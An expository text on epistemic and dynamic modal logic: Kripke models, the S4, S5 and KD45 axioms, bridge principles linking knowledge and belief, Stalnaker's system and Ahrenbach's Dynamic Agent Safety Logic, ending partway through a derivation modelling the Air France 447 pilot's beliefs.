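# Modal logics of knowledge, belief, action and safe action, and Löb's Obstacle for agents that reason about themselves

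## Possible worlds, operators and axioms

Epistemic logic is the branch of philosophical logic that uses formal languages to study knowledge and belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), G. H. von Wright began its modern study in 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) gave it the possible-worlds interpretation that later work builds on. Computer scientists and economists now develop the field alongside philosophers, because they also need to reason about agents with incomplete information.

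The same machinery extends to action. Some logics, such as Seth Ahrenbach's Dynamic Agent Safety Logic, describe an agent with four kinds of operator: what it knows, what it believes, what its actions bring about, and which of those actions are safe. These logics have a problem when the agent can reason about sentences that mention its own knowledge or belief. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) argues that the most popular logics of knowledge and belief then become inconsistent, and attributes this to a theorem about mathematical proof that Martin Löb proved in 1955. The tools needed to follow his argument are the same for all four operators.

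### Worlds and arrows

The language has atomic sentences p, q and so on, which have no inner structure, and the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or), → (if … then) and ↔ (if and only if). It also has operators. K_i φ means "agent i knows that φ" and B_i φ means "agent i believes that φ", where φ can be any sentence of the language, including one that already contains an operator. For example, K_i K_i p means "i knows that i knows that p". Logicians write a box, □, when a point holds for any operator of this type.

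A Kripke model, the standard structure for interpreting such a language, has three components:

- a non-empty set of possible worlds;
- an accessibility relation for each agent and each attitude, so that agent i has one relation for knowledge and another for belief;
- a valuation, which fixes for every atom the worlds where that atom is true.

We can picture the relations as arrows between worlds. A knowledge arrow from world w to world v means that v is compatible with everything agent i knows at w, and a belief arrow means that v is compatible with everything i believes at w. Two worlds may agree on every atom but have different arrows, so the agent may know different things at each.

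The box formula K_i φ is true at w exactly when φ is true at every world that i's knowledge arrows reach from w. The clause for B_i φ is the same, with belief arrows instead of knowledge arrows. The dual operator ⟨K_i⟩φ abbreviates ¬K_i¬φ. It is true at w when φ is true at at least one of the worlds that i's knowledge arrows reach from w, so it means that φ is compatible with everything i knows. The general symbol for the dual of a box is the diamond, ◇.

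Formulas are true or false at a particular world. Blackburn, de Rijke and Venema, in *Modal Logic*, compare a formula to a small automaton that stands at one world and can explore the structure only by moving to neighbouring ones. Every □φ is therefore true at a world with no outgoing arrows, even □(p ∧ ¬p), because there is no accessible world where φ is false.

### Five axioms and a rule

A frame consists of a model's worlds and arrows, without the valuation. A formula is valid on a frame when it is true at every world under every valuation. Each of the familiar axioms is valid on exactly those frames whose arrows meet a particular geometrical condition.

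| Axiom | Formula | In words | Condition on the arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| K (distribution) | □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ) | Whoever knows an implication and its "if" part also knows its "then" part | None |
| T (truth) | □φ → φ | What the agent knows is true | Reflexive: every world has an arrow to itself |
| D (consistency) | □φ → ◇φ | The agent does not believe both φ and ¬φ | Serial: every world has at least one outgoing arrow |
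| 4 (positive introspection) | □φ → □□φ | Whoever knows φ knows that they know it | Transitive: if arrows run from w to v and from v to u, one runs from w to u |
| 5 (negative introspection) | ¬□φ → □¬□φ | Whoever does not know φ knows that they do not | Euclidean: if arrows run from w to v and from w to u, one runs from v to u |

T is valid on exactly the reflexive frames, those where every world has an arrow to itself. If a world has that arrow, whatever holds at all worlds accessible from it also holds at the world itself. If some world w lacks the arrow, we can make p true everywhere except at w. Then □p is true at w but p is false there, so T fails. D fails at the dead ends just described, where the agent would believe a contradiction. A reflexive frame has no dead ends, so every frame that validates T also validates D.

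Axiom K needs no condition on the accessibility relation because the truth clause guarantees it. If φ → ψ and φ both hold at every accessible world, so does ψ. The truth clause also guarantees the rule of necessitation, by which □φ is a theorem whenever φ is. The rule applies only to theorems, so it differs from the formula φ → □φ, which would make the agent know every truth. An operator that obeys axiom K and necessitation is called normal, so every operator that a Kripke model interprets by the clause above is normal.

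If K_i is normal, the agent knows every theorem, however long the proof, and every consequence of what it knows. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, and no person has it. A common reply is to read K_i as the knowledge of an idealized reasoner, or as what follows from a person's knowledge whether or not they have drawn the conclusion.

### S4, S5 and KD45

A logic in this field is a package of axioms, closed under necessitation and modus ponens (from φ and φ → ψ, infer ψ). The three that matter most are:

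- **S4**: K, T and 4. A logic of knowledge with positive but not negative introspection.
- **S5**: K, T and 5. The usual logic of knowledge in computer science and economics, where knowledge arrows connect the worlds that an agent cannot tell apart.
- **KD45**: K, D, 4 and 5. The usual logic of belief, which may be false but must be consistent.

Almost everyone accepts T for knowledge, but the introspection axioms, 4 and 5, are disputed. Axiom 5 requires an agent to have a complete overview of its own information, which suits the hyper-rational players of game theory. Ahrenbach calls it "clearly invalid for humans". Hintikka rejected it because accessibility is not symmetric. Someone who knows little can regard as possible a state in which they know more, but from that state the original one is no longer possible. He accepted axiom 4, positive introspection, which is fairly natural on his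 reading of knowledge as what a person could come to know from what they know now. S4 is therefore usually associated with him, although he used his own semantics and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes S4 as only the closest candidate. Timothy Williamson, however, objects to axiom 4 with an argument from slightly inexact observation.

### A model with three worlds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Aspects of Multi-Modal Logic* uses a small model from Halpern, Samet and Segev to show that knowledge and belief can differ. To illustrate the model, let p be "the runway is free", and let the agent be a pilot who can always tell fog from clear air. She sees the runway in clear air, but in fog she sees nothing and assumes that it is free.

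| World | Situation | p | Knowledge arrows to | Belief arrows to | K p | B p | B K p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear air, runway free | true | 1 | 1 | true | true | true |
| 2 | Fog, runway free | true | 2, 3 | 2 | false | true | false |
| 3 | Fog, runway blocked | false | 2, 3 | 2 | false | true | false |

The only belief arrow from world 3 runs to world 2, where p is true, so B p is true at world 3. The pilot believes that the runway is free, but p is false at world 3, so she is wrong. K p is also false there, because a knowledge arrow runs from world 3 to itself. At world 2 her belief is true, but it is not knowledge, because a knowledge arrow runs from world 2 to world 3. K p is therefore false at world 2, the only world compatible with her beliefs at world 3, which makes B K p false at world 3. She believes that the runway is free without believing that she knows it.

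The knowledge arrows in this model are reflexive and Euclidean, as S5 requires. The belief arrows are serial, transitive and Euclidean, as KD45 requires. They are not reflexive, because world 3 has no belief arrow to itself.

Now remove the knowledge arrow from world 3 to world 2. In the story, suppose that a lorry blocks the runway and its headlights show through the fog. In world 3 the pilot sees them and rules out a free runway. In world 2 there are no headlights, but she draws no conclusion from their absence, so world 3 stays open to her. K ¬p is now true at world 3 and false at world 2. Negative introspection would require that at world 2 she know that she lacks this knowledge, i.e. K ¬K ¬p. But a knowledge arrow still runs from world 2 to world 3, where she does know ¬p, so K ¬K ¬p is false and axiom 5 fails. (The old belief arrows no longer fit this story. With them, the pilot at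 world 3 would know that the runway is blocked and believe that it is free, which the usual axioms linking knowledge to belief forbid.)

Positive introspection still holds after that change, because the remaining knowledge arrows are transitive. It fails if we instead add a knowledge arrow from world 1 to world 2 in the original model, as if the air in world 1 were hazy enough that the pilot could not quite rule out fog. At world 1 she still knows p, since p is true at worlds 1 and 2, but at world 2 she does not know p. So at world 1 she knows p without knowing that she knows it. Williamson's objection roughly follows this pattern, using a chain of situations, each hard to distinguish from the next, in which the agent stops knowing a proposition before it stops being true.

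### Soundness, completeness and Sahlqvist's theorem

One way to define a logic is to list axioms and take as theorems the formulas that have a finite derivation. Another is to choose a class of frames and take the formulas that are valid on all of them. A logic is sound for a class of frames when all its theorems are valid on every frame in the class, and complete when every formula valid on all those frames is a theorem. For example, S5 is sound and complete for the frames whose relation is an equivalence relation (reflexive, symmetric and transitive).

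Soundness is usually easier to prove than completeness, and it lets us show that an axiom does not follow from others by finding a frame that validates the others and a model on that frame where the axiom fails. The headlights example does this for S4 and axiom 5. Its knowledge arrows are reflexive and transitive, so everything S4 proves is true in it, but axiom 5 is false. The Open Logic Project's *Showing Systems are Distinct* uses this method to separate T from D. A model with the pilot's belief arrows works for this, because the arrows are serial but at world 3 she believes p when p is false.

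Soundness also shows that S4, S5 and KD45 are consistent, meaning that they do not prove a contradiction. A model with a single world and one arrow from that world to itself is reflexive, serial, transitive and Euclidean, so every theorem of these logics is true there, and no contradiction is. This proof might not extend to a language with added sentences that refer to the agent's own knowledge, because those sentences come with extra assumptions that the one-world model need not satisfy.

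Completeness used to require a separate proof for each new logic. In 1975 Henrik Sahlqvist showed that for a large class of axioms one can read it off from their shape. As the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sahlqvist theorem* sets it out, the basic case is an implication. Its "then" part must be positive, with every atom under an even number of negations. Its "if" part may use only ∧, ∨ and ◇ to combine two kinds of material: atoms behind any number of boxes, and negative formulas, in which every atom stands under an odd number of negations. For any such axiom:

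1. There is a condition on frames, in ordinary first-order logic (quantifiers over worlds and statements about arrows), that matches the axiom, and a mechanical procedure finds it.
2. The logic that results from adding the axiom to K is complete for the frames that meet the condition.

Axiom 4, □p → □□p, shows how the procedure works. If □p is true at world x, the smallest set of worlds where p could be true is the set of worlds one arrow away from x. Substituting that set for p turns □□p into the claim that every world two arrows away from x is also one arrow away, which is transitivity. The procedure also works for axiom 5 once it is contraposed into ◇□p → □p, and gives the Euclidean condition.

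Sahlqvist's theorem is most useful for axioms that nobody has studied before. Ahrenbach proposes two unfamiliar principles about belief and relies on the theorem to show that the logics containing them are complete. The theorem does not cover every formula. Blackburn and colleagues point out that some fairly simple modal formulas define frame conditions that no first-order formula can express. A well-known example is □(□p → p) → □p, the modal form of Löb's theorem.

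### Axiom 4 from T and 5

The list for S5 above omits axiom 4, but S5 agents still have positive introspection because any reflexive and Euclidean relation is also transitive. Suppose an arrow runs from x to y. Since x also has an arrow to itself, the Euclidean condition gives an arrow from y back to x. If another arrow runs from y to z, then y has arrows to both x and z, so the same condition gives an arrow from x to z.

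By completeness there must then be a derivation, and the Open Logic Project's *Proofs in Modal Systems* gives one in six lines. In the notation for knowledge:

1. K_i φ → ⟨K_i⟩K_i φ. Axiom T gives K_i ¬K_i φ → ¬K_i φ; contrapose it.
2. ⟨K_i⟩K_i φ → K_i ⟨K_i⟩K_i φ. This is axiom 5 with ¬K_i φ in place of φ.
3. K_i φ → K_i ⟨K_i⟩K_i φ. From lines 1 and 2.
4. ⟨K_i⟩K_i φ → K_i φ. This is axiom 5 for φ, contraposed.
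5. K_i ⟨K_i⟩K_i φ → K_i K_i φ. Apply necessitation to line 4, then distribute with axiom K.
6. K_i φ → K_i K_i φ. From lines 3 and 5.

Anyone who wants to reject positive introspection for knowledge therefore has to drop either negative introspection or T, in addition to axiom 4.

The derivation uses axiom T only at line 1, to obtain K_i φ → ⟨K_i⟩K_i φ. Any other principle that yields this formula would work equally well with axiom 5, for belief as well as for knowledge. D and 5 alone do not yield it. Suppose there are three worlds, with an arrow from world 1 to world 2 and all four possible arrows within the pair of worlds 2 and 3. This relation is serial and Euclidean, but it is not transitive, because arrows run from world 1 to world 2 and from world 2 to world 3 but not from world 1 to world 3. KD45 therefore has to include 4 as a separate axiom.

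## Knowledge and belief in one logic

The simplest way to build a logic with both operators is to combine the axioms of S5 for knowledge with those of KD45 for belief. Logicians call the result the fusion of the two systems. Nothing in it connects the knowledge arrows to the belief arrows, so an agent can know that the runway is blocked and believe that it is free. To rule this out, we need axioms that contain both operators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these axioms bridge principles.

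Three such axioms recur in the literature. Each has something to be said for it, but two of them, combined with standard axioms for the separate operators, make belief and knowledge the same thing. (Only one agent matters here, so the formulas below leave out the subscript i.)

### The linking axioms

| Axiom | In words | Condition on the arrows |
|---|---|---|
| K φ → B φ | Whoever knows φ believes φ | Every belief arrow is also a knowledge arrow |
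| B φ → K B φ | Whoever believes φ knows that they believe it | If a knowledge arrow runs from w to v and a belief arrow from v to u, a belief arrow runs from w to u |
| B φ → B K φ | Whoever believes φ believes that they know it | If a belief arrow runs from w to v and a knowledge arrow from v to u, a belief arrow runs from w to u |

The condition for K φ → B φ is that every belief arrow is also a knowledge arrow. Whatever holds at all worlds compatible with the agent's knowledge then also holds at all worlds compatible with its beliefs. There can be fewer belief arrows than knowledge arrows because the agent's beliefs may rule out worlds that are compatible with its knowledge.

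This axiom is part of the old analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. Edmund Gettier's counterexamples of 1963 describe people whose justified belief is true only by luck. They show that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge, but leave open whether knowledge requires belief. Williamson (2000), who argues that knowing is a mental state, assumes only "initially" that it entails believing. A possible counterexample is a nervous examinee who once learned a date and now gives it correctly, convinced that she is guessing. If she knows the date, she knows something she does not believe. An idealized reasoner with full access to what it knows would not be in her position, which may be why epistemic logicians rarely worry about the axiom.

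If B φ → K B φ holds, the agent knows what it believes. The idea, as Klein, Roy and Gratzl (2018) explain in *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection*, is that a belief is a mental state the agent can access, whereas knowledge requires truth, which the agent cannot access directly. The same idea supports ¬B φ → K ¬B φ, which means that the agent knows what it does not believe.

To see why B φ → K B φ requires the frame condition, suppose that a knowledge arrow runs from w to v and a belief arrow from v to u, but no belief arrow runs from w to u. Let p be true at exactly the worlds that belief arrows reach from w. Then B p is true at w. But p is false at u, so B p is false at v, and K B p is false at w. A similar argument, with a belief arrow from w to v and a knowledge arrow from v to u, gives the condition for B φ → B K φ.

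The axiom B φ → B K φ is the most controversial of the three. Someone who believes that it will rain tomorrow would not usually claim to know it. Stalnaker (2006), in *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, adopts the axiom because by belief he means subjective certainty, a stronger concept, and a person who is certain of something takes herself to know it. Klein and colleagues call the axiom Strong Belief. They agree with Wolfgang Lenzen that there are many concepts of belief, each with its own logic, and place Stalnaker's close to what Lenzen calls being convinced. Ahrenbach, who used the axiom himself in DASL, now calls it Overconfident Belief.

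The model of the pilot in the fog satisfies K φ → B φ and B φ → K B φ. Strong Belief fails in it because world 2 has a belief arrow to itself and a knowledge arrow to world 3, but no belief arrow to world 3.

### How belief collapses into knowledge

Take K φ → B φ and Strong Belief, and add belief consistency and negative introspection for knowledge. Four implications then form a chain:

1. B φ → B K φ. This is Strong Belief.
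2. B K φ → ¬B ¬K φ. This is belief consistency (axiom D) for the formula K φ.
3. ¬B ¬K φ → ¬K ¬K φ. Contrapose K ¬K φ → B ¬K φ, an instance of K φ → B φ.
4. ¬K ¬K φ → K φ. This is axiom 5 for knowledge, contraposed.
5. B φ → K φ. From lines 1 to 4.

Since K φ → B φ also holds, the two operators are equivalent. If knowledge obeys the truth axiom as well, the agent has no false beliefs.

For example, suppose a pilot is certain that the runway is free when it is blocked. By Strong Belief, she believes that she knows it is free. She does not know it, because it is false. By negative introspection, she knows that she does not know it, so she also believes that she does not know it. Her two beliefs contradict each other, which belief consistency forbids.

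The proof does not use B φ → K B φ, positive introspection or any distribution axiom, so weakening those would not block it. A logic that allows an agent to have false beliefs must give up one of the four premises.

Dropping belief consistency allows the agent to believe a contradiction, and dropping K φ → B φ again allows an agent who knows that the runway is blocked to believe that it is free. A milder option is to keep K φ → B φ only for formulas without operators, i.e. plain facts about the world. This stops the proof, because line 3 applies the axiom to ¬K φ. But the result is hardly better, since the mistaken pilot then knows that she does not know the runway to be free, and at the same time believes that she does know it.

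Kraus and Lehmann do without Strong Belief. Stalnaker and Ahrenbach keep it and give up negative introspection for knowledge.

| Principle | Kraus and Lehmann | Stalnaker | Static part of DASL |
|---|---|---|---|
| K φ → φ | axiom | axiom | axiom |
| K φ → K K φ | theorem | axiom | not a theorem |
| ¬K φ → K ¬K φ | axiom | not a theorem | not a theorem |
| B φ → ¬B ¬φ | axiom | axiom | axiom |
| Axioms 4 and 5 for belief | theorems | theorems | axioms |
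| K φ → B φ | axiom | axiom | axiom |
| B φ → K B φ | axiom | axiom | axiom |
| ¬B φ → K ¬B φ | theorem | axiom | theorem |
| B φ → B K φ | not a theorem | axiom | axiom |
| B φ ↔ ¬K ¬K φ | not a theorem | theorem | theorem |

All three systems also have axiom K and necessitation for both operators, as axioms and rules or as consequences of the rest.

### Kraus and Lehmann's system

Kraus and Lehmann's logic, published in 1988, was an early attempt to combine knowledge and belief in one system, for agents with incomplete information. In Ahrenbach's list, knowledge has axioms K, T and 5, belief has K and D, and the axioms K φ → B φ and B φ → K B φ link the two. Necessitation applies only to knowledge.

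Belief nevertheless turns out to obey all of KD45:

- **Necessitation.** If φ is a theorem, so is K φ, and K φ → B φ then yields B φ.
- **Positive introspection.** B φ implies K B φ, which implies B B φ.
- **Negative introspection.** B φ and K B φ are equivalent, by B φ → K B φ in one direction and the truth axiom in the other. So if B φ is false, K B φ is false too, and axiom 5 for knowledge gives K ¬K B φ, which is equivalent to K ¬B φ. K φ → B φ turns this into B ¬B φ.

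This agent is fully aware of what it knows, what it does not know and what it believes. It can still have false beliefs about the runway, but not about whether it knows something. Lines 2 to 4 of the collapse proof remain valid without Strong Belief and imply B K φ → K φ, so if the agent believes that it knows something, it does know it. If it believes φ without knowing φ, then by negative introspection it knows that it does not know φ, and by K φ → B φ it also believes this.

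The pilot in the fog is an agent of this type, aware that she is only assuming the runway is free. Belief in this system is therefore closer to a working assumption than to conviction. The logic cannot represent a pilot who is sure but wrong, which is a serious limitation for modeling accidents.

### Stalnaker's system

Stalnaker starts from S4 for knowledge and adds belief consistency, the principle that knowledge implies belief (K φ → B φ), Strong Belief, and the principles that agents know what they believe (B φ → K B φ) and what they don't believe (¬B φ → K ¬B φ). He accepts positive introspection for knowledge only provisionally. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* connects Hintikka's defence of the principle with evidence so conclusive that further inquiry could give no reason to stop believing.

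Stalnaker rejects negative introspection because of the case of the mistaken pilot. A person who falsely believes something does not know it, but he points out that she could not know that she does not know it "without having inconsistent beliefs".

The central theorem of the system is B φ ↔ ¬K ¬K φ, which means that an agent believes φ exactly when, for all it knows, it knows φ. Lines 1 to 3 of the collapse proof show that B φ implies ¬K ¬K φ. For the other direction, suppose ¬K ¬K φ. Then K φ holds at some world compatible with the agent's knowledge. By K φ → B φ, the agent also believes φ at that world, which gives ¬K ¬B φ. The contrapositive of ¬B φ → K ¬B φ is ¬K ¬B φ → B φ, so B φ follows.

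We can now treat belief as an abbreviation for ¬K ¬K. Belief consistency then becomes ¬K ¬K φ → K ¬K ¬φ, which is not provable in S4. Adding it to S4 as an axiom gives the logic S4.2. The corresponding frame condition is convergence: if knowledge arrows run from w to x and from w to y, there is a world z that both x and y can reach by a knowledge arrow. Klein and colleagues show that S4.2, together with the definition of belief as ¬K ¬K, yields exactly Stalnaker's system. Stalnaker can therefore start from knowledge and obtain belief by weakening it, whereas the traditional analysis starts from belief and adds conditions to reach knowledge.

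A different pilot illustrates this kind of belief. She watches a display, which shows that the runway is free. She is certain that the display works, but the display may have frozen. As before, p means that the runway is free.

| World | Situation | p | Knowledge arrows to | Belief arrows to | K p | B p | B K p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Display works, runway free | true | 1 | 1 | true | true | true |
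| 2 | Display frozen, runway free | true | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | false | true | true |
| 3 | Display frozen, runway blocked | false | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | false | true | true |

At world 3 the pilot is sure that the runway is free, but it is not. She does not know that it is free, but she cannot rule out world 1, where she would know it, so K ¬K p is false and negative introspection fails. World 2 resembles Gettier's cases, because her belief that the runway is free happens to be true but is not knowledge, since it rests on a frozen display.

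World 2 also shows that true belief need not be knowledge in Stalnaker's system, which Klein and colleagues prove with a similar three-world model. But the axioms allow the two to be the same, since they all hold if we take any KD45 model of belief and define K φ as "φ and B φ". Klein and colleagues also use this construction in proving that the theorems of his system that are only about belief are exactly the theorems of KD45. Any difference between a lucky true belief and knowledge must therefore come from the arrows we choose to draw, not from the axioms.

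*Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief* (2017) argues that the linking axioms seem plausible because of an equivocation on "knowledge", which can mean either what the agent knows from evidence it already has or what it could come to know from evidence available to it. Even K φ → B φ can fail in the second sense, since a pilot who could learn that the runway is free by reading an instrument may not yet believe that it is. The paper's own logic has separate operators for knowledge and knowability and defines belief in terms of both. The objection seems right to me only as a warning about how to read K, so it does not change the formal results above.

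### The static part of DASL

Ahrenbach (2017), in *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer*, developed Dynamic Agent Safety Logic to analyse aviation accidents. Apart from its operators for action and safe action, the logic has these axioms:

- for knowledge, K and T, with necessitation;
- for belief, KD45, with necessitation;
- as links, K φ → B φ, B φ → B K φ and B φ → K B φ.

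Knowledge has neither introspection axiom, and Ahrenbach remarks that it is weaker here than in most epistemic logics. He does not list ¬B φ → K ¬B φ, but it follows. Suppose ¬B φ. Axiom 5 for belief gives B ¬B φ, and substituting ¬B φ for φ in B φ → K B φ gives K B ¬B φ. The formula B ¬B φ implies ¬B φ, because belief consistency gives ¬B B φ and axiom 4 for belief then gives ¬B φ. This implication is a theorem, so the agent knows it, and K ¬B φ follows from K B ¬B φ.

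All of Stalnaker's axioms except positive introspection for knowledge, K φ → K K φ, are therefore theorems of static DASL. Conversely, Klein and colleagues prove that Stalnaker's system without this axiom still yields KD45 for belief, so static DASL and the weakened system are the same logic. B φ is still equivalent to ¬K ¬K φ in this logic, because the proof does not use positive introspection for knowledge.

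The hardest part of their result to prove is that an agent who believes φ and believes ψ also believes φ ∧ ψ, though the proof is short. The agent believes K ψ by Strong Belief, so by the equivalence there is a world v, compatible with its knowledge, where K K ψ holds. The agent knows that it believes φ, so B φ also holds at v. By the equivalence, a knowledge arrow then runs from v to a world w where K φ holds. K ψ also holds at w, because K K ψ holds at v. So K(φ ∧ ψ) holds at w, which makes B(φ ∧ ψ) true at v. The agent therefore does not know that it does not believe φ ∧ ψ. The contrapositive of ¬B φ → K ¬B φ, applied to φ ∧ ψ, then gives B(φ ∧ ψ).

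Without positive introspection, the linking axioms are stronger than the definition of belief as ¬K ¬K. Klein and colleagues also study the logic with only this definition, the truth axiom and convergence. An agent in this logic may believe p and believe q without believing p ∧ q, and may lack introspection about its own beliefs. DASL avoids this because it keeps the linking axioms.

Adding a world 4 to the display model gives an agent of DASL without positive introspection. The runway is free at world 4 too, a belief arrow runs from world 4 to world 1, and knowledge arrows run from world 4 to worlds 1, 2 and 4 but not to world 3. At world 4 the pilot knows that the runway is free, because it is free at worlds 1, 2 and 4. But at world 2 she does not know it, so at world 4 she does not know that she knows it, although she believes that she knows it.

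The agent in this logic has perfect access to its beliefs but limited access to its knowledge. It treats each of its beliefs as knowledge, sometimes mistakenly. This makes the logic better suited to analyzing accidents than Kraus and Lehmann's system. In his study of Air France 447, Ahrenbach attributes to the pilot a mistaken belief that stall protections were active, and infers that the pilot lacked negative introspection about the data his action required. In DASL every false belief involves such a failure, because the agent believes that it knows φ when it does not, and so cannot know that it does not know φ.

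It is less clear what kind of belief this is. Klein and colleagues argue that when knowledge lacks positive introspection, the axioms do not support reading B as probability, and they doubt that the axioms support Stalnaker's reading of B as certainty. Static DASL is one of the logics they study, so the same doubt applies to it.

### The agent's trust in its own beliefs

In all three systems the agent believes, of each φ, that if it believes φ then φ is true. The formula is B(B φ → φ), and KD45 proves it by cases:

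1. B φ → B(B φ → φ). The implication φ → (B φ → φ) is a tautology, so necessitation and axiom K give this line.
2. ¬B φ → B ¬B φ. This is axiom 5 for belief.
3. B ¬B φ → B(B φ → φ). ¬B φ → (B φ → φ) is also a tautology, so necessitation and axiom K apply again.
4. B(B φ → φ). The agent either believes φ or does not. Line 1 covers the first case, and lines 2 and 3 the other.

The proof uses neither belief consistency nor positive introspection. In a model, the result follows from the Euclidean condition. If a belief arrow runs from w to v, applying the condition with v as both targets gives an arrow from v to itself. So at every world compatible with the agent's beliefs, whatever the agent believes at that world is true there.

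Stalnaker's system and DASL prove something stronger, B(B φ → K φ). If the agent believes φ, Strong Belief gives B K φ. If it does not believe φ, it believes that it does not. Either way, it believes B φ → K φ, the conditional that the collapse proof would have made true. Kraus and Lehmann's agent does not have this belief, because the pilot in the fog believes she is assuming something she does not know.

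B(B φ → φ) makes the agent immodest. Since belief distributes over conjunction, the agent believes that any finite list of its beliefs contains no errors, and few people would say that about themselves. But it would also be strange for an agent not to believe B φ → φ for a particular φ, because it would have to consider it possible that it believes φ and φ is false, while being fully aware of whether it believes φ.

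The formula also seems harmless. Beliefs can still be false under it. In the fog, with the runway blocked, the pilot believes B p → p even though it is false. The formula does not create new beliefs either. The pilot believes that if she believes the runway is blocked, then it is blocked, but she does not therefore believe that it is blocked. In symbols, B(B ¬p → ¬p) is true in her model and B ¬p is false, so the model refutes B(B φ → φ) → B φ, the modal form of Löb's theorem for belief. KD45 therefore does not prove Löb's formula, at least while the language has no sentences that refer to the agent's own beliefs in the way Löb's proof requires.

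## Action and safe action

The operators for knowledge and belief describe an agent at a single moment. An action takes the agent to a new moment, where the facts and what the agent knows about them may be different. Three main families of logic describe this change. They differ in whether actions have names and in whether a formula can state that someone actually performs an action, and both differences matter for safety.

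### Dynamic logic, model change and "sees to it that"

Computer scientists invented dynamic logic to reason about programs. It has a name for every action, and [a]φ means that φ is true after every possible execution of a. The dual ⟨a⟩φ means that a has a possible execution after which φ is true. In a model, arrows labelled a run from each state to the states that a can lead to, so [a] is a box like K or B. Dynamic logic builds complex actions from simple ones by sequence, choice, repetition and test. *Action theories* (Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, 2018) gives the example of felling a tree by chopping for as long as the tree is standing.

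Dynamic epistemic logic applies the same idea to information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, the logic's operators describe actions that transform a whole model. To evaluate [a]φ, we construct the model that results from a and check whether φ is true there. An announcement, for example, removes the worlds where the announced sentence is false.

"Sees to it that" (stit) logics come from philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* (2009) describes how they model time as a tree whose branches are possible histories. An agent's choice at a moment rules out some histories, but usually cannot narrow them to one. The agent sees to it that φ if φ is true on every history that its present choice leaves open. A stricter version also requires that φ be false on some history through that moment, so no agent sees to it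 that 2 + 2 = 4.

Stit logics usually describe an action only by its result. A safety rule such as "no hard nose-up input without stall protection" restricts a type of input regardless of its result, so a logic that names actions can state it more directly. For this reason, DASL is a dynamic epistemic logic, and it adds a distinction between doing something and doing it safely.

### The language and the update

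DASL adds two operators to K_i and B_i. The formula [i,(A,a)]φ means "after i does a, φ is true", and [i,(A,a),S]φ means "after i does a safely, φ is true". Here a is an action token, a particular event that might occur, and A is the action structure that contains it. S is a fixed label for safety. When only one agent acts, we can shorten the operators to [a]φ and [a,S]φ.

Every token a has two formulas. The precondition pre(a) is true where a is possible, and the safety precondition pre_s(a) is true where a is safe. Ahrenbach requires pre_s(a) to be the stricter of the two. For a nose-up input, pre(a) might be that the controls respond, and pre_s(a) that they respond and stall protection is active. These conditions have to come from outside the logic. For their earlier static logic in *Formal Analysis of Pilot Error with Agent Safety Logic*, Ahrenbach and Alwyn Goodloe took such conditions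 from a flight safety manual.

An action structure also has knowledge and belief arrows, which run between tokens instead of worlds. An arrow from a to b means that when a occurs, the agent thinks b may be what occurred. To construct the model that results from an action:

1. Pair each world w with each token a such that pre(a) is true at w. The pairs (w,a) are the new worlds.
2. Draw a knowledge arrow from (w,a) to (v,b) if there was one from w to v and there is one from a to b. Do the same for belief arrows.
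3. Use the postconditions of the action to decide which atoms are true at each pair.

In Ahrenbach's example, one person reads a slip of paper naming an Oscar winner while another watches. With two nominees, X and Y, there are two worlds and two tokens, "reads X" and "reads Y". Only two of the four world-token pairs remain, because nobody can read X if Y won. The reader can tell the tokens apart, so her only arrow from each pair leads back to that pair, and she knows who won. The watcher cannot tell them apart, so he still has arrows between the pairs and knows that she knows the winner without knowing who it is.

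Step 3 needs a repair because its definitions are circular. Ahrenbach defines the postcondition of an atom p by whether p is true after the update, and defines the update partly by the postconditions. The usual approach, covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, is to substitute formulas for atoms. Each action assigns p a formula, and p is true after the action exactly where that formula was true before. For most atoms the formula is the atom itself, because the action does not change them.

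A token leads from a world w to at most one new world, (w,a). This makes the truth clauses simple:

| Formula | True at w when |
|---|---|
| [a]φ | pre(a) is false at w, or φ is true at (w,a) |
| ⟨a⟩φ | pre(a) is true at w, and φ is true at (w,a) |
| [a,S]φ | pre_s(a) is false at w, or φ is true at (w,a) |
| ⟨a,S⟩φ | pre_s(a) is true at w, and φ is true at (w,a) |

If we put a tautology, written "true", in place of φ, then ⟨a⟩true is equivalent to pre(a), and ⟨a,S⟩true is equivalent to pre_s(a).

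### The axioms SP and PR

Two axioms govern the new operators. Ahrenbach labels them SP and PR:

- **SP:** [a]φ → [a,S]φ. Whatever is bound to follow from an action also follows from doing it safely.
- **PR:** ⟨a⟩φ → B⟨a,S⟩φ. An agent acts only if it believes that it is acting safely.

SP holds because every safe execution of a is also an execution of a. The converse fails. When a nose-up input is unsafe, [a,S]φ is true for every φ, including "the aircraft does not stall", because there is no safe execution in which φ could be false. But the input may well stall the aircraft.

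The axiom PR connects action with the agent's mind. It lets an observer infer from a control input what the pilot believes about the aircraft. Ahrenbach wants the flight computer to make this inference.

### Air France 447

Air France 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 216 passengers and 12 crew on board, according to BTW Media. Ahrenbach models one moment, a little over two hours into the flight. Ice had probably blocked a Pitot probe, which measures airspeed. The airspeed indicators gave different readings, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computer switched from Normal Law to Alternate Law 2, a mode with fewer protections against a stall. The pilot then pulled the nose up hard.

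Let a be the hard nose-up input and s its safety precondition. Ahrenbach takes s to be that the aircraft is in Normal Law and that the left, middle and right indicators all show cruising speed. The derivation has seven lines:

1. ¬s. The aircraft was in Alternate Law 2, and the left and middle indicators showed a very low speed. (Nobody recorded the right one, and Ahrenbach assumes it was correct.)
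2. ⟨a⟩true. The pilot made the input.
3. B s. From line 2 by PR, with "true" in place of φ.
4. ¬K s. From line 1, because only truths can be known.
5. B K s. From line 3 by Strong Belief (B φ → B K φ).
6. ¬K ¬K s. By belief consistency, line 5 gives ¬B ¬K s. Whatever is known is also believed, so ¬K ¬K s follows.
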